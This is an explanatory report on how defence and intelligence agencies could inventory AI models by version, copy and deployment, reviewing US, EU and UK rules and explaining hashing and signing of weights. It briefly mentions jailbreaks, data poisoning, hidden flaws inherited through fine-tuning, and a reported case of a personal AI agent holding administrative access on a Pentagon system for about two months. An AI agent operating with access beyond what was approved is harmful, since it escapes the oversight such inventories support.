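# Keeping an inventory of AI models in defence and intelligence networks

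## What is counted, and why

Defence and intelligence agencies run AI models from several suppliers at once, on networks ranging from ordinary office systems to those that carry top secret material. A model inventory is an agency's record of which models it has, where each copy is stored, who is responsible for it, which accounts and keys give access to it, and what happens to it when its use ends. Armed forces have long kept lists of radios, rifles and software licences. Unlike a radio, a model can be in several places at once, because it is largely a file that anyone with access can copy. A model can also arrive inside another product that the agency bought under a different name, so the people using it may not know it is there.

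Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and most of that concerns the Department of Defense. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, although only Congress can officially change the name.) Very little of what happens on classified networks is public. Published rules show what officials should record there, which is weaker evidence than seeing what they actually record.

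### The units

A *model* is a trained AI program. It consists of its *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces, and the code that runs them. The weights matter most for security, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, even without the supplier's consent. A *version* is one exact set of weights, so any change to the numbers makes a new version, even if the product name stays the same. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on extra material) and compressing the weights to fit smaller machines both make new versions.

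A *copy* is one stored instance of a version, and backups count as copies. An *enclave* is a network, or part of one, with its own classification level and access rules. A *deployment* is a version that an agency has made available in one enclave for a stated purpose. A *use case* is a task people use AI for, such as summarising maintenance reports. Most government lists count use cases. An *agent* is a model set up to take actions through software tools, usually under its own account or a user's. Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The *registry* is the running system that holds the inventory, and an *entry* is its record of one deployment.

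Retrieval-augmented generation is a common arrangement that resembles fine-tuning but creates no new version of the model, so it adds nothing to the agency's count of versions. Software looks up passages in a document library and gives them to the model along with the user's question. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes how defence contractors use this method to keep secrets out of the model. The sensitive text stays in the library, which the agency must then guard, and the weights do not change.

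An invented example shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose an agency buys one model from one supplier. It keeps the original and fine-tunes a second version on its own unclassified supply records. It offers both versions in three enclaves, one unclassified, one secret and one top secret. In each enclave, each version is installed on two servers and has one backup. Both versions are used only for answering questions about spare parts.

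Two versions, each deployed in three enclaves, make 2 × 3 = 6 deployments. Each deployment has three copies, two on servers and one backup, so there are 6 × 3 = 18 copies.

| Unit | Count in the invented agency | What someone would use the count for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | 1 | Managing the contract |
| Version | 2 | Testing, since the two can behave differently |
| Deployment | 6 | Finding who approved each one, and for what |
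| Copy | 18 | Guarding against theft; deleting everything at the end |
| Use case | 1 | Reporting what the agency does with AI |

All of these numbers are correct. A spokesman could truthfully tell a reporter that the agency has one AI model while its security officer counts 18 files. If someone finds bad data in the supply records used for the fine-tuning, the problem affects one version, three deployments and nine copies. A list of use cases has only one entry for all of these, so it wouldn't help the agency find them.

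The counts can also change independently. If staff in all three enclaves start using the original version to translate foreign manuals as well, use cases go from one to two. Deployments go from six to nine, because a deployment is defined partly by its purpose, and the copies stay at 18. If fifty employees each build an agent on the fine-tuned version, the agency has fifty more agents that can act on its networks but no more copies of the weights.

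Officials do not always say what they are counting. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that "about 90%" of the move away from one supplier's models on classified systems was complete. What remains would be very different depending on whether that figure counts systems, users, deployments or copies. The invented agency could switch off all six deployments and report 100% while still holding all 18 copies.

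President Trump has directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI" in official documents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. A search of newer records for "AI" alone will probably miss some relevant ones.

### Enclaves and impact levels

The US military keeps separate data networks for different levels of secrecy. The DoD's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for secret traffic, and a further service for top secret material. Intelligence agencies use a top secret network called JWICS. No single scan can cover all these networks, so an agency has to compile its inventory from several sources.

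An impact level grades a cloud service by the sensitivity of the information it may hold. It does not identify a network, although people often use the two interchangeably. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared network infrastructure, sets out the grades in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs safeguards, and unclassified national security systems. National security systems are government systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions, and they follow separate security rules. IL6 covers classified information up to secret. Several enclaves can share a grade, so an inventory entry that lists only "IL6" does not show which network a model is on.

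"IL7" is less clearly defined. The 2025 guide stops at IL6 and leaves missions above secret to other policies. DISA once had a section on clouds beyond Level 6 but removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The label is still in use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* ties it to "highly restricted data". Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, puts both IL6 and IL7 at secret and below. This is probably a mistake, because IL6 already reaches secret in DISA's guide. An entry that gives only "IL7" as a location is too vague to be of much use, so it should also name the network.

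### How a model gets onto the network

Many models arrive as a service hosted by a supplier. The weights sit in a data centre run by the supplier or a cloud company working with it. Staff send questions and get answers, but the agency never has the weights. The service need not use the public internet. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the company's secret-level cloud, which connects directly to SIPRNet and is operated by cleared US citizens. When an agency buys a finished application this way, the provider secures the hardware, the operating system and the application, under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The agency's "mission owner", the program manager who sets up the service, decides the policy for its use.

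It is less clear who can see what the staff type. Their questions pass through machines run by the supplier or its host, so only contracts and technical design stop the operator from reading them. OpenAI has given an assurance that data from its Pentagon service stay isolated within the government environment and do not train its public or commercial models, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). That assurance covers training but not which people can read the logs. For the inventory, the agency can count its own deployments but has to take the supplier's word for the exact version and the number of copies.

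An agency can also get the model's weights from the supplier and install them in a closed enclave. The agency then holds the file and its administrators can see how the model is used, but the supplier sees only what the agency sends back. The agency also takes on nearly all the work. When a cloud is on the mission owner's premises, DISA makes the owner responsible for every component, including the physical machines. Models with published weights suit this route well, and Michael described open-source suppliers in May 2026 as a new effort for the department.

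In an intermediate case, the agency installs weights on machines it rents from a cloud company. The DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) generally makes the provider responsible for the cloud infrastructure and the mission owner (here, the agency) responsible for the software it puts there. The inventory entry therefore needs to name both, because the agency controls the weights but stores them on the provider's disks.

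An inventory is most likely to miss a model that is built into another company's product. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way. German reports that, under a 2024 deal, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the platforms and cloud services that hosted it. Soldiers used Claude as part of Maven, Palantir's military software. The product company is usually well placed to see how the model is used, because requests pass through its software. How much the model's developer can see depends on contracts that are mostly not public.

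A purchase record names the product but can easily omit the model. Ask Sage sells government staff a single interface to several commercial models, and by German's count it had 14,000 teams in 27 US agencies as subscribers in April 2026. A list built from invoices would show "Ask Sage" but not which models those teams were using. The model behind a product can also change while the product stays the same. According to what Michael told Vincent and other reporters, Maven users had tried both OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by September 2026.

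The same supplier's model can come in by more than one of these routes. ChatGPT inside Maven and ChatGPT on an unclassified chat platform need separate entries because they may be different versions, with different hosts and different people able to read the logs.

### The present scale

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and covers IL6 and IL7 environments for "lawful operational use". The first version that morning named all but Oracle, which joined within hours.

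The release on the eight agreements does not show how many versions or copies of models are now on secret networks. Michael sorted the companies into open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS", so a single deployment could involve two of the eight, one as developer and the other as host. Signing an agreement also does not put a model on a network. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the firms were already on contract and others were still settling details, and the announcements gave no date on which the models would become available.

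More is public about the unclassified side. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's own generative AI website, where military members, civilian employees and contractors can chat with commercial models and have them work on files. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026, and that all three are at IL5. The department counted 1.3 million users in May and more than 1.7 million by the end of August, out of an intended three million or so. Those users have built more than 100,000 agents. A January memorandum made the site compulsory for the Navy and Marine Corps, telling their organisations to move to it by 30 April.

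GenAI.mil is easy to confuse with the Pentagon's separate classified projects. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, relays a report that GenAI.mil already hosts models from seven companies at IL6 and IL7. But in the same article Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the platform's move to higher classification levels as still to come. Almost two months later, Military Times described it as a platform for unclassified work, separate from the classified projects. Most likely, somebody mistook the May agreements for a list of what was already running on GenAI.mil.

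One team's work can be spread across several platforms. A Pentagon task force builds tools for military units on GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If each platform keeps its own list, nobody can see all of that team's work in one place.

### Four questions

The inventory should show officials, for any model on any network, what is running, who is responsible for it, what it can reach and whether the agency can withdraw it.

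The inventory records the exact version of each model running, since "ChatGPT" or "Maven" could refer to any of several versions. Responsibility is harder to establish, because a model inside a product may involve a developer, a cloud host, a product company and a government program office. DISA requires a written agreement that divides security duties between the cloud provider and the mission owner, but the inventory still needs to name one official who is responsible for the whole deployment.

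What a model can reach depends far more on how it is deployed than on its weights. One official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil could not get into an email inbox and offered no connection for outside programs. With an administrator's password, the same model could reach far more. In October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet, where the contractor's credentials (the passwords or keys that prove identity to a computer) gave it administrative access for about two months. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. If WIRED's report is right, a list of approved products would not have shown that agent.

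How a model is hosted matters most when an agency withdraws it. An agency can stop using a hosted service in an afternoon, but the supplier can cut it off just as quickly, and the supplier keeps the weights either way. Weights in a closed enclave stay there until somebody finds and deletes every copy, including backups. If the model is built into another company's product, the agency needs that company to remove it and usually to have a replacement ready.

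## Deciding what must be entered under the rules in force

Before an agency designs a model inventory, it should find out which lists it already has to keep. In the United States, civilian agencies must list their AI use cases, and all agencies, including the military, must list their information systems. From October 2024 to June 2026, defence and intelligence agencies also had to list their highest-risk uses of AI. None of these rules requires a list of models by version and copy, so an agency could obey all of them without knowing which model weights are on its secret network.

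### Use cases in civilian agencies

The federal lists of AI uses began with an executive order in the last days of Trump's first term, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law, according to the trade news site FedScoop. The current rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It requires each agency to inventory its AI use cases at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version on its website.

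Two exemptions keep most military and intelligence AI out of the OMB inventory. OMB excuses the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community (the group of US intelligence agencies) from filing one. Its memorandum also does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. So a Pentagon office does not have to report even an AI that sorts help-desk tickets. The Department of Energy, a civilian agency, does file an inventory, but it leaves out models on its classified networks.

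The Pentagon still has some duties under M-25-21. The memorandum sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to services. Each agency's chief AI officer must track those uses centrally and may waive a safeguard for a particular use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it. OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from this. The Pentagon therefore needs some internal list of its high-impact uses outside national security systems, even though it doesn't have to give OMB a full inventory. It is hard to tell from outside whether this requirement covers GenAI.mil, because a site at IL5 may or may not be a national security system.

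Agencies that file must include uses at every stage from development to retirement, and uses of AI embedded in other products. OMB accepts that agencies cannot list every AI feature in office software, so it names twenty common uses that an agency may certify once rather than itemise. These include writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. Most basic and applied research is exempt.

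The form has fields for the supplier's name, the data used for training, and whether the use has an authorization to operate (a named official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system). It has no field for the model's version, the number of copies or the accounts that can reach it, so an agency could swap one version for another from the same supplier and file the same entry next year. When a use ends, the agency reports it as retired in one more inventory and can then drop it. OMB forbids reusing the old identifying number but doesn't ask whether anyone deleted the weights.

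The list is broader than a model inventory in one respect. OMB's definition of AI has no minimum level of complexity, so a small program that has learned to predict late deliveries counts as AI, just as a large language model does.

One part of M-25-21 does cover model files. Chief AI officers must ensure that their agencies inventory custom-developed AI code, and OMB treats models and weights as part of such code when it tells agencies to share it with one another. This requirement would probably cover the fine-tuned version in the previous section's hypothetical agency, if that agency were civilian. It would not cover the original version, which the agency bought, or anything in a national security system.

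After a lapse in government funding delayed the 2025 round, OMB set deadlines of 22 December 2025 for inventories and 28 January 2026 for publishing them. Agencies may withhold details that disclosure law protects, but they may not do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The published inventories listed 3,611 use cases in 56 agencies, more than double the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). This figure cannot be used to estimate how many models the agencies have, because an agency can report a common use once for all its offices and one model can serve dozens of uses. Some earlier entries were also incomplete, and GAO, Congress's auditor, told fifteen civilian agencies to correct theirs.

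A list of use cases may not be enough to carry out an order to remove a supplier's products. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their networks, along with other companies' tools based on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). A use-case entry names the company that sold a tool but not the model underneath, so an agency would have to find out some other way whether the tool was built on a DeepSeek model. The order also doesn't cover the civilian agencies' national security systems, so it gives them no reason to look for DeepSeek there, although other rules may well ban it.

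### Information systems in every agency

A much older duty covers the networks that the use-case list leaves out. Section 3505(c) of title 44 of the US Code requires the head of each agency to keep an inventory of major information systems, including major national security systems, and to update it at least yearly. The inventory must identify each system's connections to others. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the defence secretary oversees military systems and the director of national intelligence oversees those of the intelligence agencies.

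President Trump restated the duty for national security systems on 12 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Each agency must keep an inventory of all the national security systems it owns or operates, update it every year and give access to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who acts as "National Manager" for their security. The inventory only has to state how many information systems the agency has, how many of them are national security systems, and how many are not.

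The invented agency has two versions and 18 copies in three enclaves. This example assumes that each enclave is one information system and that the unclassified one is not a national security system. The agency would meet the minimum by reporting three systems, two of them national security systems and one not, whether or not it had any AI.

The memorandum gives the NSA director and the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) enough power to ask for a list of models without waiting for a new law. The director may request whatever information the job requires. The CNSS, which brings together the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA, may issue directives that every agency with a national security system must follow. They may eventually want such a list. If the NSA learned that somebody had tampered with a particular version of a model, its director could issue an emergency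 directive telling agencies to take it out of service. The agencies' system inventories would show which networks existed, but somebody would still have to search each network for the file.

Agencies sometimes disagree about which systems belong in which category. Trump gave the CNSS 60 days to set up a working group on how civilian agencies identify the two kinds of system. Calling a system a national security system also takes the AI in it out of OMB's inventory.

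### High-impact uses, from 2024 to 2026

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, dealt with the AI that OMB's rules leave out. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the details. The framework applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, and was intended to ensure that every federal use of AI came under either it or OMB's rules. It required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses every year.

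A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to national security, civil liberties or safety. Under the framework, listed activities were presumed to be high-impact. The list included tracking people in real time by their faces or other biometrics for military or police action, labelling somebody a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, and using AI as the only means of producing a finished intelligence report. A separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09, continued to cover weapons with autonomous functions.

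This sensibly directed scarce attention to the uses most likely to hurt someone, but it left out a great deal that a model inventory needs. The invented agency's spare-parts assistant would almost certainly not have been high-impact, so none of its six deployments would have been listed, not even the two on the top secret network. Yet a thief would want a powerful model's weights whether the agency used it for targeting or for spare parts.

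The framework also exempted tests of a commercial or freely available model if the agency ran them only to decide whether to buy it and was not using the model in its operations. The exemption spares officials paperwork on products they may reject. But a trial can put the model's weights on a server, and if the agency decides against buying, those files may remain there without appearing in any inventory.

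Department heads could add their own categories of high-impact or prohibited AI. They had to keep unclassified public lists of what they added, with classified annexes where needed. The lists named categories of use, not individual models.

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The phrase almost certainly includes the framework, since it was the main guidance issued under NSM-25. The order to keep the inventory was rescinded with it. Trump did not tell agencies to discard their existing inventories, and an agency can still keep one on its own authority.

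### The policy due in September 2026

NSPM-11 provided for a replacement. Section 3(c) directed the CNSS and the head of OMB to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The 90-day deadline was 3 September 2026. By early October, neither the policy nor any official notice that it existed was public.

The policy could be late, or agencies could be following one that outsiders can't see. The CNSS secretariat has to run a portal where system owners can get its guidance on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due on the same day as the policy.

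The new official term, "super intelligence", makes the policy harder to search for, but for now it has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the president's science adviser has until late November to propose a legal definition. It could be wider or narrower than the existing one and, if Congress adopts it, may change what software agencies have to list.

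Whether the policy requires an inventory is also unknown. "Reporting requirements" could mean a yearly list, or reports of accidents or waived safeguards. The best clue is that Trump wanted the policy to match the civilian rules, including M-25-21, as far as appropriate. If its drafters copied the civilian inventory requirement, defence and intelligence agencies would again have to list use cases, this time including those that are not high-impact. They would still not have to list versions or copies.

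Agencies would also need time to act on the guidance. Once it is out, each agency head must update the agency's policies to match, and the White House set no deadline for the first update. A separate joint strategy on AI risk, including basic security practices for the national security agencies, was due on 3 October. It could also include an inventory rule, because an inventory of assets is normally among the first things a security standard requires.

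Other parts of NSPM-11 will be hard to carry out without a detailed list. For instance, agencies have to make sure that no company materially changes a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and they can hardly do that without recording which version they have.

### Arguments over NSPM-11

The administration justifies NSPM-11 by arguing that responsibility belongs with people in the chain of command. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use at every level. It describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

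In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, broadly supports the memorandum's approach. He thinks those who already hold authority should be accountable, and that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. But he says a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and he wants Congress to write the accountability provisions into law.

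In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights, whereas NSM-25's framework listed prohibited uses and set minimum safeguards. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the same memorandum as a turn towards caution because it requires testing and bans unlawful surveillance.

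These readings conflict less than they seem to. Klare compares NSPM-11 with what the Trump administration had issued before, and by that standard it does add restraints. EPIC compares it with Biden's framework, which was far more detailed and already required realistic testing before high-impact use. On the narrower question of records, EPIC has the stronger argument so far. Making a commander answerable for AI is useful only if the commander can find out what AI the command is running. Biden's framework ordered an inventory of at least the riskiest uses, while NSPM-11 left that to a policy that nobody outside government has seen.

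Suppliers may feel the effects before the public does. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that it expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms. An agency could use such terms to require a supplier to report each version it installs. This may be the only practical way to get the information for a service that the supplier hosts.

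### Acts of Congress

Section 1512 of the annual US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI and machine learning systems it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy has to cover data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and unauthorized access, and extend the department's existing cybersecurity rules. Section 1513 adds security requirements for buying AI.

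The Pentagon could write a policy for all its AI systems without listing them, leaving each office to work out what it has. In practice, though, an auditor would need a list to check whether the policy reached every system. Section 1533 of the same act deals more directly with the models. It sets up a cross-functional team to assess and oversee the department's AI models, and the team can assess only the models it knows about.

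In June 2026 Nguyen urged lawmakers to put the main elements of NSPM-11 into the next defence and intelligence bills. That would make the accountability provisions harder to undo, since a later president can cancel a memorandum as easily as Trump cancelled NSM-25. Legislation would help an inventory only if Congress also specified what agencies should count.

### Rules within single departments

The most detailed public requirement is in a Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to generate or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record goes into the evidence package that accompanies the software, much like a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components.

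Unlike the earlier rules, this instruction requires teams to record model versions, but only for models used to make software. The team must record the version if a programmer has a model write part of a logistics program, but the instruction requires no record if an analyst has the same model summarise intercepted messages. Still, it shows that the department thinks version-level records are practical, at least for teams already used to documenting their code.

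A department can extend its own AI rules beyond the scope of OMB's government-wide ones, as DHS has done. Its revised AI directive, in force since September 2026, applies to the department's intelligence elements and to AI in its national security systems. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons.

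Critics think this undoes much of the directive. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. He pointed out that a waiver has no expiry date and that nobody has to notify Congress or the public. The criticism is mainly about surveillance, but it matters for records too. An agency whose rules allow such waivers should note each one in the inventory entry for the model concerned. Otherwise a later reader will assume the ordinary rules applied.

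### The European Union and Britain

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. A system that also has a civilian or policing use is still covered, so a recruitment tool sold to both companies and a defence ministry would probably fall under the Act. The American civilian inventory instead exempts the defence ministry as an institution, including its help-desk software.

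The AI Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and border control. Much of it will be public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. A defence ministry could handle secret systems the same way, registering each one in full and limiting who may read the entry, which is safer than leaving it off the list. But each entry again covers a system, so the database won't show how many copies of a model a ministry holds.

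Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It puts senior officers in the ministry's organisations in charge of ensuring that AI is used responsibly. This settles who should answer questions about a model, but those officers would still need a record of the versions and copies in use to answer them.

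The table compares the rules that involve some kind of list.

| Rule | Unit counted | Main exemptions | Frequency | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US civilian agencies) | Use case | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research | At least yearly | Yes, apart from details that disclosure law protects |
| NSPM-12 (US national security systems) | Information system | No agency is exempt | Yearly | None required; open to the NSA director |
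| NSM-25 framework (US, rescinded June 2026) | High-impact use | Lower-impact uses, trials before purchase, most research | Yearly | Categories that departments added |
| NSPM-11, section 3(c) (US) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No public text by early October 2026 |
| Pentagon software instruction | Model, version and dataset used to make or test software | Models used for other work | Continuous, for each software effort | None required; part of the software's evidence package |
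| EU AI Act database | High-risk AI system | Exclusively military, defence or national security uses | At registration, then kept current | Mostly public, with a restricted section |

An agency that wants to know where its models are will have to set itself a higher standard than the public rules do. It can avoid doing the work twice by recording, in each entry of the model inventory, the identifying numbers of the information system the model runs on and of any use case it supports. Staff can then produce the required lists from the inventory. They can't build the inventory from those lists, because a list of systems or use cases doesn't include the versions and copies of each model.

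## Writing the entry for one model

An agency that wants to record every version and copy has to design its own form. Many of the facts in a deployment's entry describe the version or particular copies. If the invented agency's staff typed the supplier, contract and training data into all six of its entries, they would have to correct several entries whenever one of those facts changed, and they would eventually miss one.

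Keeping separate, linked records for each version, deployment and copy works better. The deployment record lists the network, the purpose and the person responsible, and links to a version record and the records of its copies. An official who opens the entry sees all these records together.

### Identity and descent

The version record starts with the supplier, the model's name and the supplier's version label. People search by name, and the supplier will probably use the label when it warns customers about a fault. But the label can stay the same when the weights are different. An administrator can put the wrong weights in a folder, and a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its public name. The record therefore also needs a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the weights, so that anyone with the file can check it is the right one.

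An agency can't compute a hash for a hosted service, because it never has the file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national cybersecurity agencies, has published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It says that whoever compiles the bill should mark a value as unknown if the producer gives no version or the compiler has no access to the file. A blank is worse, because it could also mean that nobody asked. For a hosted model, the agency can at least add the supplier's label and the date the supplier gave it.

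The descent fields cover the base version, the data used for fine-tuning and any compression. If researchers find a hidden flaw in the supplier's original model, the fine-tuned version may well have inherited it, but its hash won't show that the two are related. The agency needs the base version's name and hash to trace the connection. If the supply records turn out to contain bad data, it also needs to know which versions were trained on them, so the entry should identify the dataset by date and preferably by hash.

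Compressing a model lets it run on a much cheaper machine. A model with 70 billion numbers takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte. This helps a unit in the field, but also anyone who steals the model. The compressed version may give different answers, so it needs its own tests.

### How hashing and signing work

SHA-256 is a widely used method of computing a hash. It works the same way on a one-page letter and on a file of weights:

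1. The program divides the file into blocks of 64 bytes, padding the end to fill the last block.
2. It starts with a fixed 256-bit number and mixes the first block into it by a set series of calculations.
3. It mixes the second block into the result, then the third, and so on to the end of the file.
4. The last 256-bit number is the hash. People usually write it as 64 characters, using the digits and the letters a to f.

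The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter produces a hash that looks nothing like it, beginning 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same one, so for practical purposes a match proves that two files are identical. The check is also quick. A server that reads half a gigabyte a second gets through the 140-gigabyte file in just under five minutes.

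A hash mismatch proves much less than a match. Changing even one of the model's 70 billion weights changes the hash completely, so a fine-tuned version has a different hash from the original. If the invented agency searched its disks for the original version's hash, it could find at most nine of its 18 copies. The other nine are of the fine-tuned version, and only the descent fields connect them to the original. An agency ordered to remove a supplier's model would therefore miss any fine-tuned copies if it searched only for the hashes the supplier provided.

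Even an unchanged version can have several hashes. If an administrator converts the weights to another file format or encrypts a backup, the file's hash changes although the weights stay the same. Large models also often come as several files. The agency can hash each file and then hash the list of results, but it then has to keep the list as well.

A hash is only as trustworthy as the place it came from. Someone who tampers with the weights on a supplier's download page could replace the hash on the same page, and the altered file would then pass the check. A digital signature protects against this:

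1. The supplier creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its customers.
2. It computes the hash of the weights.
3. It uses the hash and the private key to compute a signature, which it sends along with the file.
4. The agency computes the hash again from the file it received, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

The signature check fails if anyone has changed the file. Forging a valid signature requires the private key, so the agency has to get the matching public key by a route it trusts. For a closed enclave, someone may have to carry the key in by hand.

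A signature shows who vouched for the weights but not whether the weights are sound, since a supplier can sign a model without knowing that someone corrupted its training data. Once the agency fine-tunes the model, the supplier's signature no longer matches the weights, so the agency has to sign the new version itself and protect its own private key.

The G7 list includes a signature for the bill of materials but no separate one for the model. The bill contains the hash of the model's weights, so a signature on the bill covers the weights indirectly, as long as somebody recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the bill.

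### Location, purpose and limits

Each copy needs a record of the machine or storage system that holds it, the team that looks after it and the date somebody last checked its hash. The agency needs the location to delete the copy and the date to know how recently someone confirmed the file was there.

The deployment record names the enclave and the highest classification of material that users may put into the model there. The weights need their own classification because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The invented agency fine-tuned its version on unclassified records, so it can run the same version in all three enclaves. If it had used secret maintenance reports, it would have to treat the weights as secret, and an administrator who didn't know this might copy them to an unclassified server.

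A full list of copies would also be very useful to a thief, because it shows which buildings hold the weights of which models, including any in poorly guarded backup stores. An agency may need to classify the whole list more highly than any single entry, and let most staff see only their own deployments.

The purpose field can be short, but "data analysis" would be too vague, because it fits nearly anything. "Answers questions about spare parts" gives an inspector something to compare with the logs. The users field shows whom to warn if the model fails, and whether people it wasn't meant for are using it. The entry should also list forbidden uses. A mechanic who trusts the spare-parts assistant might well ask it whether a worn part is safe to fly on for another week, and this could become routine unless somebody has ruled it out in writing. Forbidden uses may come from the supplier's contract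 or from the agency's own rules, and the entry should show which, because the agency can relax only its own rules.

### Responsibility and terms

The entry should give the accountable owner's post and name, because military staff change jobs often and the night shift needs a specific person to call. A deputy's name helps too. If the owner field is empty, offices pass requests to fix or switch off the model to one another, since each can reasonably say it belongs to somebody else.

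An authorization to operate usually covers a whole information system, which may contain several models. Each model's entry needs the authorization's reference number, the name of the official who signed it and its expiry date. The entry should also record whether the documents the official saw described this version of the model. Otherwise a team can replace the model inside an approved system and keep operating under an approval that was not given for the new model.

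A test score is useful only if the reader knows which version was tested, on what material and when. The easiest mistake is to test the supplier's original and quote the result for the fine-tuned version. Including the hash of the tested version prevents this, because anyone can compare it with the hash in the entry. If nobody has tested the version in the entry, the field should be marked "not tested".

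The contract and licence terms determine whether the agency may fine-tune the model, whether the supplier must announce changes, and what the agency has to return or delete when the contract ends. If the entry omits these terms, staff may keep weights they no longer have the right to hold. The entry only needs the main dates and restrictions, with a reference to the full contract.

If the model is inside another company's product, such as Maven, the entry must name the product. Someone investigating a fault in the product can then find out which models it uses, and someone removing a model can find every product that depends on it. The accounts and keys connected with the model belong in a separate, better-protected record, and the entry should only point to that record. Everyone who reads the inventory could see a password stored in the entry itself.

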